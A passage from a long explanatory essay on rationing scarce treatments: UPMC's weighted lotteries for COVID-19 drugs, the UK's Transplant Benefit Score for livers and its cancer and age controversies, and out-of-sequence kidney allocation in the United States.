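An equal lottery gives every eligible patient the same chance, while a weighted lottery gives every patient some chance but raises or lowers it for certain groups. ProbFair is in effect a weighted lottery that a clinic repeats every day.

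First come, first served ignores who would benefit, as a lottery does, but a patient's chance depends on how quickly they find a doctor who knows about the drug. Hospitals use it by default partly because it needs almost no organization. In February 2022, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Those at highest risk for severe COVID-19 often least likely to get* reported that the healthiest Americans over 65 had been the most likely to receive antibody treatment. An equal lottery would have given some of those doses to sicker people.

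### The remdesivir lottery in Pennsylvania

In the spring of 2020, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital system, did not have enough of the antiviral drug remdesivir. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* how they spread one hospital's supply across 21 hospitals and allocated it by weighted lottery. They believe this was the first weighted lottery for a scarce treatment in clinical medicine.

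The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) gives the reasons for most of the weights.

| Patient | Change in chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a disadvantaged neighborhood | 25% higher | Death rates in very poor areas were more than twice those in better-off ones |
| Frontline essential worker | 25% higher | These workers keep services running and take risks for others |
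| Likely to die within a year of another illness | 50% lower | Less to gain from treatment |
| Already on a ventilator or heart-lung machine | 50% lower | New evidence that remdesivir helped these patients less |

The changes are relative to a baseline, which is the number of courses divided by the number of eligible patients the hospitals expected before the next delivery:

$$\text{chance} = \frac{\text{courses}}{\text{expected patients}} \times (1 + \text{sum of changes})$$

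The draw worked like this:

1. Every day, the allocation team received an automatic list of newly admitted patients with COVID-19.
2. A team member, such as a hospital pharmacist, phoned each patient's doctor to confirm that the patient was eligible and to ask about the patient's job and prognosis. The patient's address settled the question of neighborhood.
3. Staff in Pittsburgh, who could not see patients' demographic details, drew a random number from 1 to 100 for each patient. A patient with a 75% chance won if the number was 75 or lower.

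White, McCreary and colleagues give the example of a nurse's aide from a poor neighborhood who entered the lottery when the baseline chance of getting the drug was 50%. Two increases, each 25% of that baseline, raised his chance to 75%. The number drawn was 11, so he got the drug. Patients who lost could not enter again the next day.

Like the hospitals' crisis plans, the policy gave the decision to a separate team so that treating doctors would not have to ration. Patients, families and doctors could appeal if they thought the team had a fact wrong, such as a patient's address, but not because they objected to the lottery itself.

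Over 24 days, 93 patients were eligible and 55 received a course of remdesivir. Healio's *Weighted ‘lottery’ increased access to remdesivir early in COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reports that essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighborhoods made up 56% of the patients and received 61% of the courses. The weighted lottery therefore gave them about 34 courses, about three more than the 31 they could have expected from an equal lottery.

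White, McCreary and colleagues found that the weights significantly raised both groups' lottery chances of getting the drug, from 47% to 60% for essential workers and from 48% to 57% for people from disadvantaged neighborhoods. But these increases follow from the formula, so they show only that staff applied it. The study had too few patients to tell whether either group was more likely to get the drug in practice.

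The lottery was still partly first come, first served. To avoid leaving drugs unused, the team set the baseline slightly high, and the supply ran out three days before the shortage ended. Anyone who became eligible in those three days presumably had no chance of getting the drugs.

### A lottery that turned into a queue

UPMC held a second lottery in the winter of 2021–22 for an antibody injection that protects people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that the first delivery contained 450 doses, while more than 200,000 people might have qualified. A committee limited the draw to the 10,834 with the weakest immune systems and entered people from disadvantaged neighborhoods twice. People from these neighborhoods won 29% of the doses, compared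 with about 17% in a simulated lottery with equal chances.

Of the 450 people selected in the lottery, 125 received the injection, 181 declined it and 86 could not be reached. Most of the rest turned out to be ineligible. Only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the injection, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. People who declined the drug were not necessarily objecting to the lottery. McCreary and colleagues suggest that people were unfamiliar with the drug, heard about it from strangers instead of their own doctors, and worried about the charge for the injection.

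New doses arrived about every two weeks, and staff repeated the draw without the people they had already treated. By late February everyone in the group had received an offer. The repeated lottery worked as a queue in random order, in which people not drawn at first waited up to about two months. It was much closer to round-robin than the remdesivir lottery, because people who still needed protection could wait for it.

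A fair rule for allocating a drug also makes little difference if the drug isn't what is scarce. Colorado set up a lottery for antibody treatment because officials feared that demand would exceed supply. By January 2021, according to Colorado Politics (2021), providers had given out hundreds of doses while thousands sat unused, partly because hospitals lacked staff.

### Whether anyone accepted the lotteries

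A committee of patients and families endorsed the remdesivir lottery before it began, but the published reports include no survey of the doctors or of the patients who lost. Staff followed the procedure on every eligible day, and every winner was offered the drug. This excellent adherence is weak evidence of acceptance because the treating doctors did not control who got the drug.

Doctors had one way to influence the draw, because they judged whether a patient was likely to die within a year. A doctor could have doubled a dying patient's chance by giving a more hopeful prognosis, much as the Oregon doctors found extra diagnoses. White, McCreary and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment could be biased or inaccurate.

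The claim that lotteries relieve clinicians of a painful choice is also untested. McCreary and colleagues suggest that doctors might have suffered moral distress if they had needed to run the antibody lottery from their own offices and refuse patients who lost, but they did not measure this distress. They also note that some people may see such a system as a threat to doctors' duty to each patient.

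The hospitals expected families to object and prepared answers for staff. If relatives accused them of playing God, staff were to reply that a lottery was the fairest way to treat everyone by the same rules (McCreary 2024, *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Covid-19*).

Much of the public disagrees. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names, and half that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors' choice, which scored higher in every country. Each person saw only one method, so a side-by-side comparison can't explain the lottery's low score.

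They also describe an earlier study of Dutch students who had to choose which of two patients would get the only hospital bed. Most students said the two were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin, and the rest picked a patient themselves. In *Public Attitudes Toward Priority Setting Principles in Health Care During COVID-19*, random selection was the least popular principle, with an average rating of 2.2, compared with 5.1 for treating the most severe cases first.

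These surveys are of the public, although the Swiss general practitioners described earlier also thought lotteries very unfair. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to behavior. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* describes experiments in which 2,007 laypeople and 1,256 clinicians often made choices that contradicted their stated preferences. Still, none of this evidence suggests that clinicians who disliked a benefit ranking would choose a lottery themselves. In Pennsylvania, a group that included ethicists, economists and doctors designed the lottery under state guidance, and a central team ran it.

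### What a lottery costs in health

As with round-robin, the share of benefit an equal lottery keeps is the average gain among all eligible patients divided by the average gain among those the benefit-maximizing rule would choose.

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by 8 percentage points for half of 100 patients and by 2 points for the other half. With 10 courses, treating the patients who benefit most first saves 0.8 lives on average, and an equal lottery saves 0.5, or about 63% as many. With 60 courses, the figures are 4.2 and 3.0, or about 71%. A weighted lottery for those 60 courses that doubled the chances of the patients who benefit more would raise this to 86% and still give every patient a chance. The remdesivir lottery treated 59% of eligible patients, so it probably lost a smaller share of the possible benefit than it would have in a worse shortage.

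The closest thing to a real estimate comes from Colorado. Xiao, Molina and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Method for Allocating Scarce COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibodies*, used the records of 9,542 patients to estimate how much antibody treatment reduced the risk of hospitalization for different kinds of people. They turned these estimates into an allocation rule and tested it on another 6,248 patients, about a fifth of whom had received antibodies during a severe shortage. They estimate that the rule would have lowered the actual hospitalization rate by 1.6 percentage points, preventing about 100 hospitalizations.

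CIDRAP's *Machine-learning monoclonal antibody allocation in pandemic could cut hospital cases* reports that the new rule could reduce hospitalizations by up to 27%, which implies a hospitalization rate of about 6.0% under the actual allocation. Xiao and colleagues put the rate without any treatment at 6.7%. On these figures, the actual allocation lowered the rate by 0.7 percentage points and the new rule would have lowered it by 2.3, so the actual allocation achieved about 30% of the new rule's benefit. But the margin of error for the 6.0% estimate is 5.0% to 7.1%, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about half.

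This gain is not a sound estimate of how much benefit is lost by using a lottery, because the actual allocation mixed first come, first served with doctors' judgments. The patients who got antibodies were also older and more often white than those who did not. Xiao and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two groups but could account only for those in the records. The article does not give the number of patients the new rule would have treated, so some of the gain may come from treating more people. Xiao and colleagues say the gain is probably an overestimate because it assumes that everyone the rule selects gets treated, whereas only 28% of those selected in the Pennsylvania antibody lottery did.

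The study does give reason to expect that a lottery would lose some of the treatment's benefit. People who were not fully vaccinated benefited more, while a weakened immune system, which doctors had treated as important, made little difference. Minnesota ranked patients by a clinical risk score when antibodies were scarce. *Using a web platform for equitable distribution of COVID-19 monoclonal antibodies* found that missing out on a referral raised the chance of hospitalization by 4.1 percentage points among unvaccinated users, and that vaccination protected people much more than a referral did. An equal lottery would give many doses to people who were already well protected.

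Xiao and colleagues also argue that explaining their rule to worried clinicians would reassure them more than a lottery would, but they did not test this.

### Learning from the draw

Hospitals can rank patients by benefit only if they know who benefits, and nobody knows this early in an epidemic. In *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, White points out that a lottery can help to find this out. Among patients with the same chance of getting a drug, only luck determines who receives it, so a difference in outcomes between those who do and those who don't is evidence of the drug's effect. Doctors' ordinary choices do not allow such a clean comparison, because doctors may give a drug to patients who are already more likely to recover.

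The remdesivir lottery had 55 winners and 38 losers, far too few to detect a fall in deaths from 15% to 10%, which would take roughly 700 patients in each group. A national lottery with shared records could have been large enough.

The argument for a lottery is therefore strongest at the start, when ranking patients would be mostly guesswork, and weakens as evidence accumulates. The University of Pittsburgh's policy allowed for this by giving a group priority if clear evidence showed it would benefit more.

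### When the worst off should come first

Even with good evidence, a hospital has to decide whether to prioritize the sickest patients or those who would gain the most. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* models this choice for ventilators. In the model, a ventilator multiplies every patient's chance of survival by the same factor, so stronger patients gain more. In the paper's example, it raises the chance of survival from 10% to 20% for vulnerable patients and from 50% to 100% for stronger ones.

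The planner cares about the average chance of survival, $\bar{x}$, and about the chance of the worst-off patient, $x_{\min}$. The better the population is doing overall, the more weight the worst-off patient gets. In the simplest version, the weight equals the overall score $v$ itself:

$$v = (1 - v)\,\bar{x} + v\,x_{\min} \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{\bar{x}}{1 + \bar{x} - x_{\min}}$$

Gradually increasing the weight on the worst off as welfare rises avoids a contradiction. If a hospital instead chose by benefit below a fixed level of welfare and put the worst off first above it, choosing by benefit could lift welfare above that level, where the other rule applies. Applying that rule could then push welfare back below the level.

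The table applies the example to 100 patients and 50 ventilators. It adds an equal lottery, which the paper does not analyze. Each percentage is the share of benefit kept.

| Expected survivors | 10 vulnerable patients | 30 vulnerable patients |
|---|---|---|
| No ventilators | 46 | 38 |
| Those who gain most first | 71 (100%) | 63 (100%) |
| Equal lottery | 69 (92%) | 57 (76%) |
| Worst off first | 67 (84%) | 51 (52%) |

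Putting vulnerable patients first saves four fewer lives when there are 10 of them, but still scores higher than the alternative (0.456 against 0.441). When there are 30, it saves twelve fewer lives and scores lower (0.389 against 0.412). The preferred rule changes at about 19 vulnerable patients, or at 15 if there are only 20 ventilators.

The lottery is never the best rule by this measure. After the draw, at least one vulnerable patient has lost and still has a 10% chance of survival. The worst off therefore do no better than when hospitals choose by benefit, and fewer people survive. Someone who values having a chance at the drug could instead count the vulnerable patients' chance of survival before the draw, which is 15%. The lottery then ranks second in both columns.

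These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model gives extra weight only to the worst-off patient, so a hospital with 40 ventilators and 41 vulnerable patients gets no extra credit for treating 40 of them. As a result, the model always favors the patients who would benefit most when vulnerable patients outnumber ventilators, which many doctors would reject. The conflict also disappears for any treatment that helps the sickest most, since both rules then choose the same people.

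The paper proves that giving the worst off more priority as conditions get worse is also consistent, so the mathematics does not show that hospitals should care less about them in a crisis. As an example of this attitude, it cites governments that protected the poorest pupils during recessions. The paper presents its model as a description of how triage guidelines work. The model also fits what staff did at a New Orleans hospital after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when they first evacuated patients who could walk and evacuated the critically ill last.

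## The United Kingdom's liver score: a benefit-maximizing rule in national use

Whenever a donor liver becomes available, transplant doctors must choose between the sickest patients and those who would gain most from it. Hospitals rarely face a similar choice with ventilators. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public agency that manages organ donation in the United Kingdom, began to rank patients nationally for most livers from brain-dead donors. The ranking uses the Transplant Benefit Score, a prediction of how much longer each patient would live with the liver than without it.

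Until then, the agency had offered each liver to a transplant center, usually the local one, and the center's doctors had chosen the patient. According to NHS England's *Schedule 2*, most centers gave priority to patients with high severity scores, which use blood tests to predict how soon someone will die without a transplant. The rule was roughly sickest first within each center, but nobody compared a center's patients with sicker ones at the other six.

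A computer now ranks patients at all seven centers for each liver, and the agency offers it to the top-ranked patient by name. Patients with only a short time to live still get offers before the ranking applies. A random draw sends about 10% of the remaining livers to a separate list of people with certain rare conditions, ordered by waiting time. This guarantees a small share to a group that does not compete on the score. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centers, which choose among their own patients.

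### Five years of predicted survival

For each patient the computer predicts two survival curves, one with the liver on offer and one without a transplant. Each curve gives the chance $S(t)$ that the patient will be alive $t$ years from now. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, the presentation that introduced the system to transplant staff, defines the score as the area between the two curves over five years:

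$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

The area under a curve is the number of years the patient can expect to live within the five-year period. If the chance of being alive stays at 80% throughout, the area is four years. The score cannot exceed five years, however long the patient would live afterwards.

The original score used 21 characteristics of the patient, including age, blood results and number of tumors, and 7 of the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes. Because the score depends partly on the donor, a patient can rank first for one liver and fifth for the next. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 patient and 6 donor characteristics.

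An invented example shows what the five-year limit does. Suppose that doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live.

| | Patient A, aged 30 | Patient B, aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1.5 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 15 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 3.5 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 37 | 13.5 |

B gets the liver, although A would gain nearly three times as many years. Both patients would survive the full five years with a transplant, so they get equal credit, and the ranking depends only on who would die sooner without one. A would come first only if the limit were longer than sixteen and a half years.

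A can still overtake patients like B later, because A's five-year gain rises to 4 years once A has only a year left without a transplant. But A has to become very ill first, and may die suddenly or become too sick for surgery in the meantime.

### Most of the predicted gain came from ranking nationally

The agency's statisticians compared four rules by simulating a year of allocation, using 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and 629 donors.

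| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival with a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Greatest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit ranking gained 681 patient-years over the existing scheme and halved the number of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant. But a national ranking by urgency prevented just as many deaths and achieved 89% of the gain in patient-years. The remaining 75 patient-years come to about three weeks per patient. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing patients nationally with a more detailed prediction, rather than from replacing urgency with benefit.

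This is to be expected, because the five-year limit makes benefit resemble urgency. An earlier American proposal, *Survival Benefit-Based Deceased-Donor Liver Allocation*, also used a five-year limit, and its benefit scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the usual severity score.

The patient-years in the simulation are predictions from survival models. A rule that ranks patients by such predictions has an advantage on this measure, so its lead over ranking by urgency could be smaller in practice.

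### What happened after 2018

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplantation did not get worse.

The longer record is more mixed. Before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the change and has been 9% to 14% since. The pandemic disrupted some of these years, and the number and quality of donor livers varied. No part of the country kept the old rule for comparison, so it is hard to tell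 how much of any change the score caused.

The scheme affected some groups more than others. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) gives figures for 1,194 patients on the list between April 2018 and March 2019, along with a simulation of a proposed update to the score.

| Group | Patients | Received a transplant | Simulated under the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
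| Aged 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| Aged 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
| Aged 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| Aged 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |
| Liver cancer | 256 | 26% | 32% |
| Alcohol-related liver disease | 320 | 53% | 53% |
| Primary biliary cholangitis | 79 | 58% | 47% |

People in their sixties were the most likely to receive a transplant, but those under 30 were also more likely than average to receive one. Patients with cancer were much less likely to receive one than any other group in the table. They made up 21% of the list and received 12% of the transplants.

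Waiting times suggest a bigger disadvantage for younger adults. TechInformed, citing a BBC report, says people aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. It gives the current gap as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another, perhaps because the age groups differ. Over the same period, death rates became similar across ages, which supporters of the score can reasonably count in its favor.

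### A wrong prediction about cancer

NHS Blood and Transplant's own monitoring committee was worried early on about how few livers the agency was offering to cancer patients. The agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme* records that by November 2019 its liver advisory group had agreed to review these patients' access to transplants.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and recalculated their scores. Adding cancer made an offer less likely, because the model predicted that patients would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. On the letter's measure of this effect, where 1 means that cancer makes no difference, small cancers scored 2.08 and large ones 1.49. In the first three years of the scheme, real patients with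 cancer were 58% more likely than those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

The likely cause is a lack of data. The score depends on predicting survival over five years without a transplant, but nearly everyone on the list has received a transplant, died or left within two years, so the later part of the survival curve is estimated from very few deaths. The statisticians also modeled patients with and without cancer separately, so errors in the two curves may not cancel out.

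Versions of the score tested in 2021 differed in the patient records and the starting year they used. These choices alone moved cancer patients' share of first places from under 3% to 24%. The number of deaths hardly changed, ranging from 42 to 52.

The working group chose between these versions partly by what seemed fair. It rejected those that put cancer patients first for fewer than 10% of livers and those that put them first more often than their share of the list. The version it recommended replaced the unreliable curves with ones built from published research, and put cancer patients first for 15% of livers. In the simulations, this version led to 48 deaths and 3,886 patient-years, compared with 49 deaths and 4,086 patient-years for the existing score. If the estimates are right, the fairer share reduced patient-years by about 5%.

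A benefit-maximizing rule might not give cancer patients their share of livers. Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues (2023), in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, estimated five-year benefit from American records. At the same severity of liver disease, patients with cancer died sooner without a transplant and usually gained more from one. At a moderate severity, for example, they gained 2.0 years, against 1.65 for patients without cancer. But most cancer patients had livers that still worked fairly well, and on average those with early-stage cancer gained 1.2 years, against 2.3 for patients without cancer.

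The British model therefore wrongly treated cancer as protective, but a correct model might still have given cancer patients less than a proportional share of livers, so their low share of transplants is not by itself evidence of a flaw. Comparing two patients who are identical except for cancer provides better evidence.

The agency updated the survival curves in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared, but the letter describes the original score with 28 characteristics. The update also moved livers to cancer patients, who tend to be older, and so reduced the share that goes to younger people, as the table of transplants by age shows.

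### Should the decades after year five count?

Correcting the prediction for cancer does not settle the complaint about age. In 2023 the *Financial Times* investigated the score's effect on younger patients. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes the investigation, in which Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". Taken literally, this is too strong for the updated score, because in the 2021 simulation of the update, patients aged 17 to 39 made up 17% of the list and received 14% of the livers (78 of 556). But a patient who ranks first for one liver because few others match the donor's blood group and size can still have waited a long time.

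Part of this dispute is factual. If young patients die on the list sooner than the model predicts, their scores are too low and better data would raise them. But even a perfect prediction would put patient B ahead of patient A, because the score counts only five years of survival.

There are good reasons for a limit. Predictions of survival without a transplant are already poor after two years and would be worse after twenty. Counting a whole lifetime would also put older patients last almost automatically. Suppose B would die tomorrow without the liver. B would gain 15 years and A would gain 37, so a lifetime score would give the liver to A, even though A could have waited three years for another. If a second liver arrived in time, treating B first would save both.

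The argument for a longer limit is the shortage of livers. If one of the two patients must eventually go without, treating B first saves 13.5 years for B, but A loses 37. A rule meant to produce the most years of life should take that into account. How much those decades should count against saving someone closer to death is a value judgment and can't be determined from survival data.

The score also measures only survival, so an extra year in poor health counts as much as one in good health. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked the agency to include quality of life, review the weight given to age, and explain the calculation publicly after independent experts had checked it.

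These requests went to a formal review of the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant (2024) said the review was meant to make sure that no patients were disadvantaged. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the critics who wrote the letter to *The Lancet*.

### What doctors, patients and the public accept

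Transplant doctors have long accepted that some patients must go without a transplant. Hann and Neuberger (2023), in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, describe a 1999 guideline under which doctors consider a transplant only if the patient has a more than 50% chance of being alive five years later with an acceptable quality of life. They write that some people who would benefit are refused because they would not benefit enough.

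Doctors disagree about the score, however. Surgeons and liver specialists in Leeds and London replied to the critics in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), and Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) answered them in the same issue of *The Lancet*. The letters don't show how many clinicians were on each side.

Germany ranks liver patients by urgency. In a German survey reported in *Benefit in liver transplantation*, Englschalk, Eser and colleagues (2018) asked 502 people (medical staff, liver patients, medical students, and university staff and students outside medicine) to place themselves on a five-point scale between favoring urgency and favoring results. The most common answer, chosen by 37%, was a moderate preference for results. People who worked in transplantation leaned further toward results than others did, while patients leaned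 more toward urgency.

The paper's summary says that patients favored treating the sickest first, but their most common answer was an even balance (35%). Patients were also reluctant to remove anyone from the list. Asked how high the risk of death within a year of surgery would have to be before they would accept removal, they most often answered 90% to 100%. The most common answer across all groups was 70% to 80%.

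The survey uses the word "benefit" but defines a good result as long survival after the transplant, and does not subtract how long the patient would survive without one. It therefore does not test the British rule. Ranking patients by survival after the transplant performed worst in the British simulation, with 95 patients dying or becoming too ill. Someone who prefers urgency to that ranking might still be happy with the Transplant Benefit Score, which gives urgency a great deal of weight.

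A person can approve of an allocation principle and still not want a computer to apply it. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 172 members of the British public online. Of these, 69% found this use of artificial intelligence acceptable, compared with 84% for its use in medicine generally. Only about 11% said using AI to allocate livers would make them less likely to donate their organs.

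Most respondents expected an algorithm to be more consistent than people (89%) and less biased (82%). Most also thought it would be less likely to consider the details of individual cases (73%) and would dehumanize healthcare (62%). When they divided 100 points among the qualities they wanted in a decision-maker, they gave more to accuracy, impartiality and consistency than to empathy or being easy to interpret.

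Clinicians may care more about explanations. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe interviews in which staff at American transplant centers were "cautiously optimistic" about artificial intelligence in liver allocation. The main themes were whether the system was explainable, transparent, fair and trustworthy. Openness matters to patients too. A young British patient learned how the score treated her age through an online calculator built by one of the score's critics, without needing to understand the formula.

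People also seem to accept using predictions to rank patients. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), 92% of those who considered a purely medical prediction found it acceptable to give a patient lower priority because of it. 70% found this acceptable when the prediction was that the patient would not take the necessary medicine. The sample was again 172 British adults, and none of these surveys covered British transplant doctors' views of the score they work with.

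### What surgeons can still decide

A surgeon can always refuse a liver. The policy makes the patient's surgeon responsible for weighing the risks of this liver against the risks of waiting for another, and the center has 45 minutes to respond. But the center can accept a named offer only for the patient named. If it declines, the liver goes to the next patient in the ranking, who may be at another center. After three refusals because of the donor or the liver's condition, or after five hours, the agency offers the liver to centers on a "fast track", and the center that takes it chooses the patient.

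Surgeons often refuse the livers offered to their patients. Between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding the first months of the pandemic, the agency offered 4,419 livers through the benefit ranking, and only 2,389 (54%) went to a patient selected by the ranking. Half of all patients who received a named offer had at least two, and one had 34. Each refusal overrides the ranking, but the surgeon may not disagree with it and may instead think the liver is too damaged or the patient too ill that day.

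Livers were more likely to go unused after the scheme began. The scheme may have contributed, but something else probably explains much of the increase. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that the odds of a liver from a brain-dead donor going unused rose by 24%, after adjusting for differences between donors. The odds rose by 27% for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, even though the rules for those livers had not changed.

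Refusals and fast-track offers can change who gets a liver. In the agency's simulation of the original score, cancer patients ranked first for only 5% of livers, but in practice they received 12% of the transplants that year. Surgeons' decisions probably account for much of the difference. If so, surgeons partly made up for the model's error about cancer, whether or not they intended to.

The agency can apply its ranking without each surgeon's approval because it controls the livers. A nurse who is given a list of patients to phone can change the order, but a surgeon has no liver until the agency offers one. A surgeon who thinks the ranking is unfair can protest only by refusing a liver for her own patient, which would not direct it to the person she thinks deserves it more. The Oregon doctors bent the rules out of loyalty to their own patients, but here that loyalty gives doctors a reason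 to accept the offer. The agency can also take action against centers that break the allocation rules.

Representatives of the profession spent about a decade helping to design the score, though an individual surgeon may never have agreed to it. The agency's first working group on a new scheme met in 2007. Participants at a 2012 conference preferred ranking by benefit, and the liver advisory group approved it in principle in 2015, after scrutiny that included patient groups.

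Surgeons also still choose the patient for many livers. Since the change, livers from donors whose hearts had stopped and fast-track livers have together made up more than a third of transplants from deceased donors. Centers may give these livers to patients who rank low on the score, or give each patient a turn. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, most centers choose the patient in greatest need, after considering how well the donor and patient match.

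## Kidneys given out of order in the United States: when practitioners depart from the ranking

British surgeons can refuse a liver for their own patient but usually cannot choose who gets it instead. In the United States, the organizations that offer organs can pass over higher-ranked patients, and in 2024 they did so for nearly one in four kidneys transplanted from deceased donors. This case offers more evidence than any of the earlier ones of what practitioners do when they stop following an allocation rule.

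### The match run

About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for ranking them, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. More than 50 organ procurement organizations (OPOs), each covering part of the country, recover organs from donors and offer them to patients. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, describe how this works:

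1. The OPO enters the donor's details into a national computer system. The system leaves out patients who are incompatible with the kidney, or whose transplant center has said in advance that it would not accept one like it. It ranks everyone else, and this ranked list is the match run.
2. The OPO offers the kidney to the first patient's center, sometimes before surgeons have removed it from the donor.
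3. The center decides on the patient's behalf. If it declines, the OPO moves on to the next patient.
4. The offers continue until a center accepts or the list runs out.

Transplant centers routinely decline kidney offers, and doing so does not break the order. Some centers decline far more often than others. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) describes a study that found a 16-fold difference between centers in how quickly patients get a kidney, partly because some surgeons have more experience with kidneys from older or sicker donors.

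The National Academies note that kidney patients rank mainly by how long they have waited. Children, people who live near the donor and people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority. Benefit also counts, since the best kidneys go first to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking as a balance between equity and utility. Unlike the British liver score, the ranking does not estimate how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. Because waiting time counts for so much, the ranking is closer to a queue than to a rule that maximizes benefit, so an organ procurement organization (OPO) that abandons it gives up something like taking turns.

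### Skipping down the list

OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines allocation out of sequence as offering or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the match run and that policy does not allow. Suppose centers decline a kidney for the first 30 patients. If the OPO then calls a center it expects to accept, and the kidney goes to the patient in 500th place, the OPO has skipped 469 people who never had an offer.

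Liyanage and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, found that nearly all out-of-sequence offers in 2022 and 2023 were "open offers", in which the organ procurement organization (OPO) lets a transplant center give the kidney to any of its patients. Centers that the OPO skipped may never learn that the kidney was available. In one case, a kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down the list, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025).

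Kidneys were once rarely given out of order. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, puts the rate at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* mentions two changes that researchers have blamed for the rise. In March 2021, the OPTN began to rank patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital together, so OPOs had to make more offers and deal with more centers. At about the same time, the government started to judge OPOs by how many of their organs were transplanted, which gave them more reason to avoid leaving a kidney unused.

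### Two kidneys from one donor

OPOs can defend a departure by saying that the kidney was poor and nobody near the top of the list wanted it. This defense is hard to check, because no index of kidney quality captures everything that surgeons consider. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* by comparing two kidneys from the same donor.

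Researchers who examined transplants from 2020 to 2024 found that the number of kidneys given out of sequence each year rose from 328 to 4,595, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors in the final year. For 4,313 donors, one kidney was given in order and the other out of order. Because both kidneys came from the same donor, the donor's age and medical history can't explain why the organ procurement organization departed from the list for only one of them.

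| | Kidney given in order | Kidney given out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list (median) | 9 | 462 |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Not yet on dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Years on dialysis, if started (median) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Female recipients | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Hours on ice (median) | 19.4 | 24.1 |

The second kidney was more likely to go to someone with private insurance who had not yet needed dialysis. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the practice creates inequality, which is probably right in part. But the table compares patients near the top of the list with patients hundreds of places down, who have usually waited less time. More of the lower-ranked patients would not have started dialysis even if the OPO had worked through every name in order. The same may be true of insurance, because most Americans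 on dialysis qualify for public coverage. A better comparison would be with the patients the OPO skipped.

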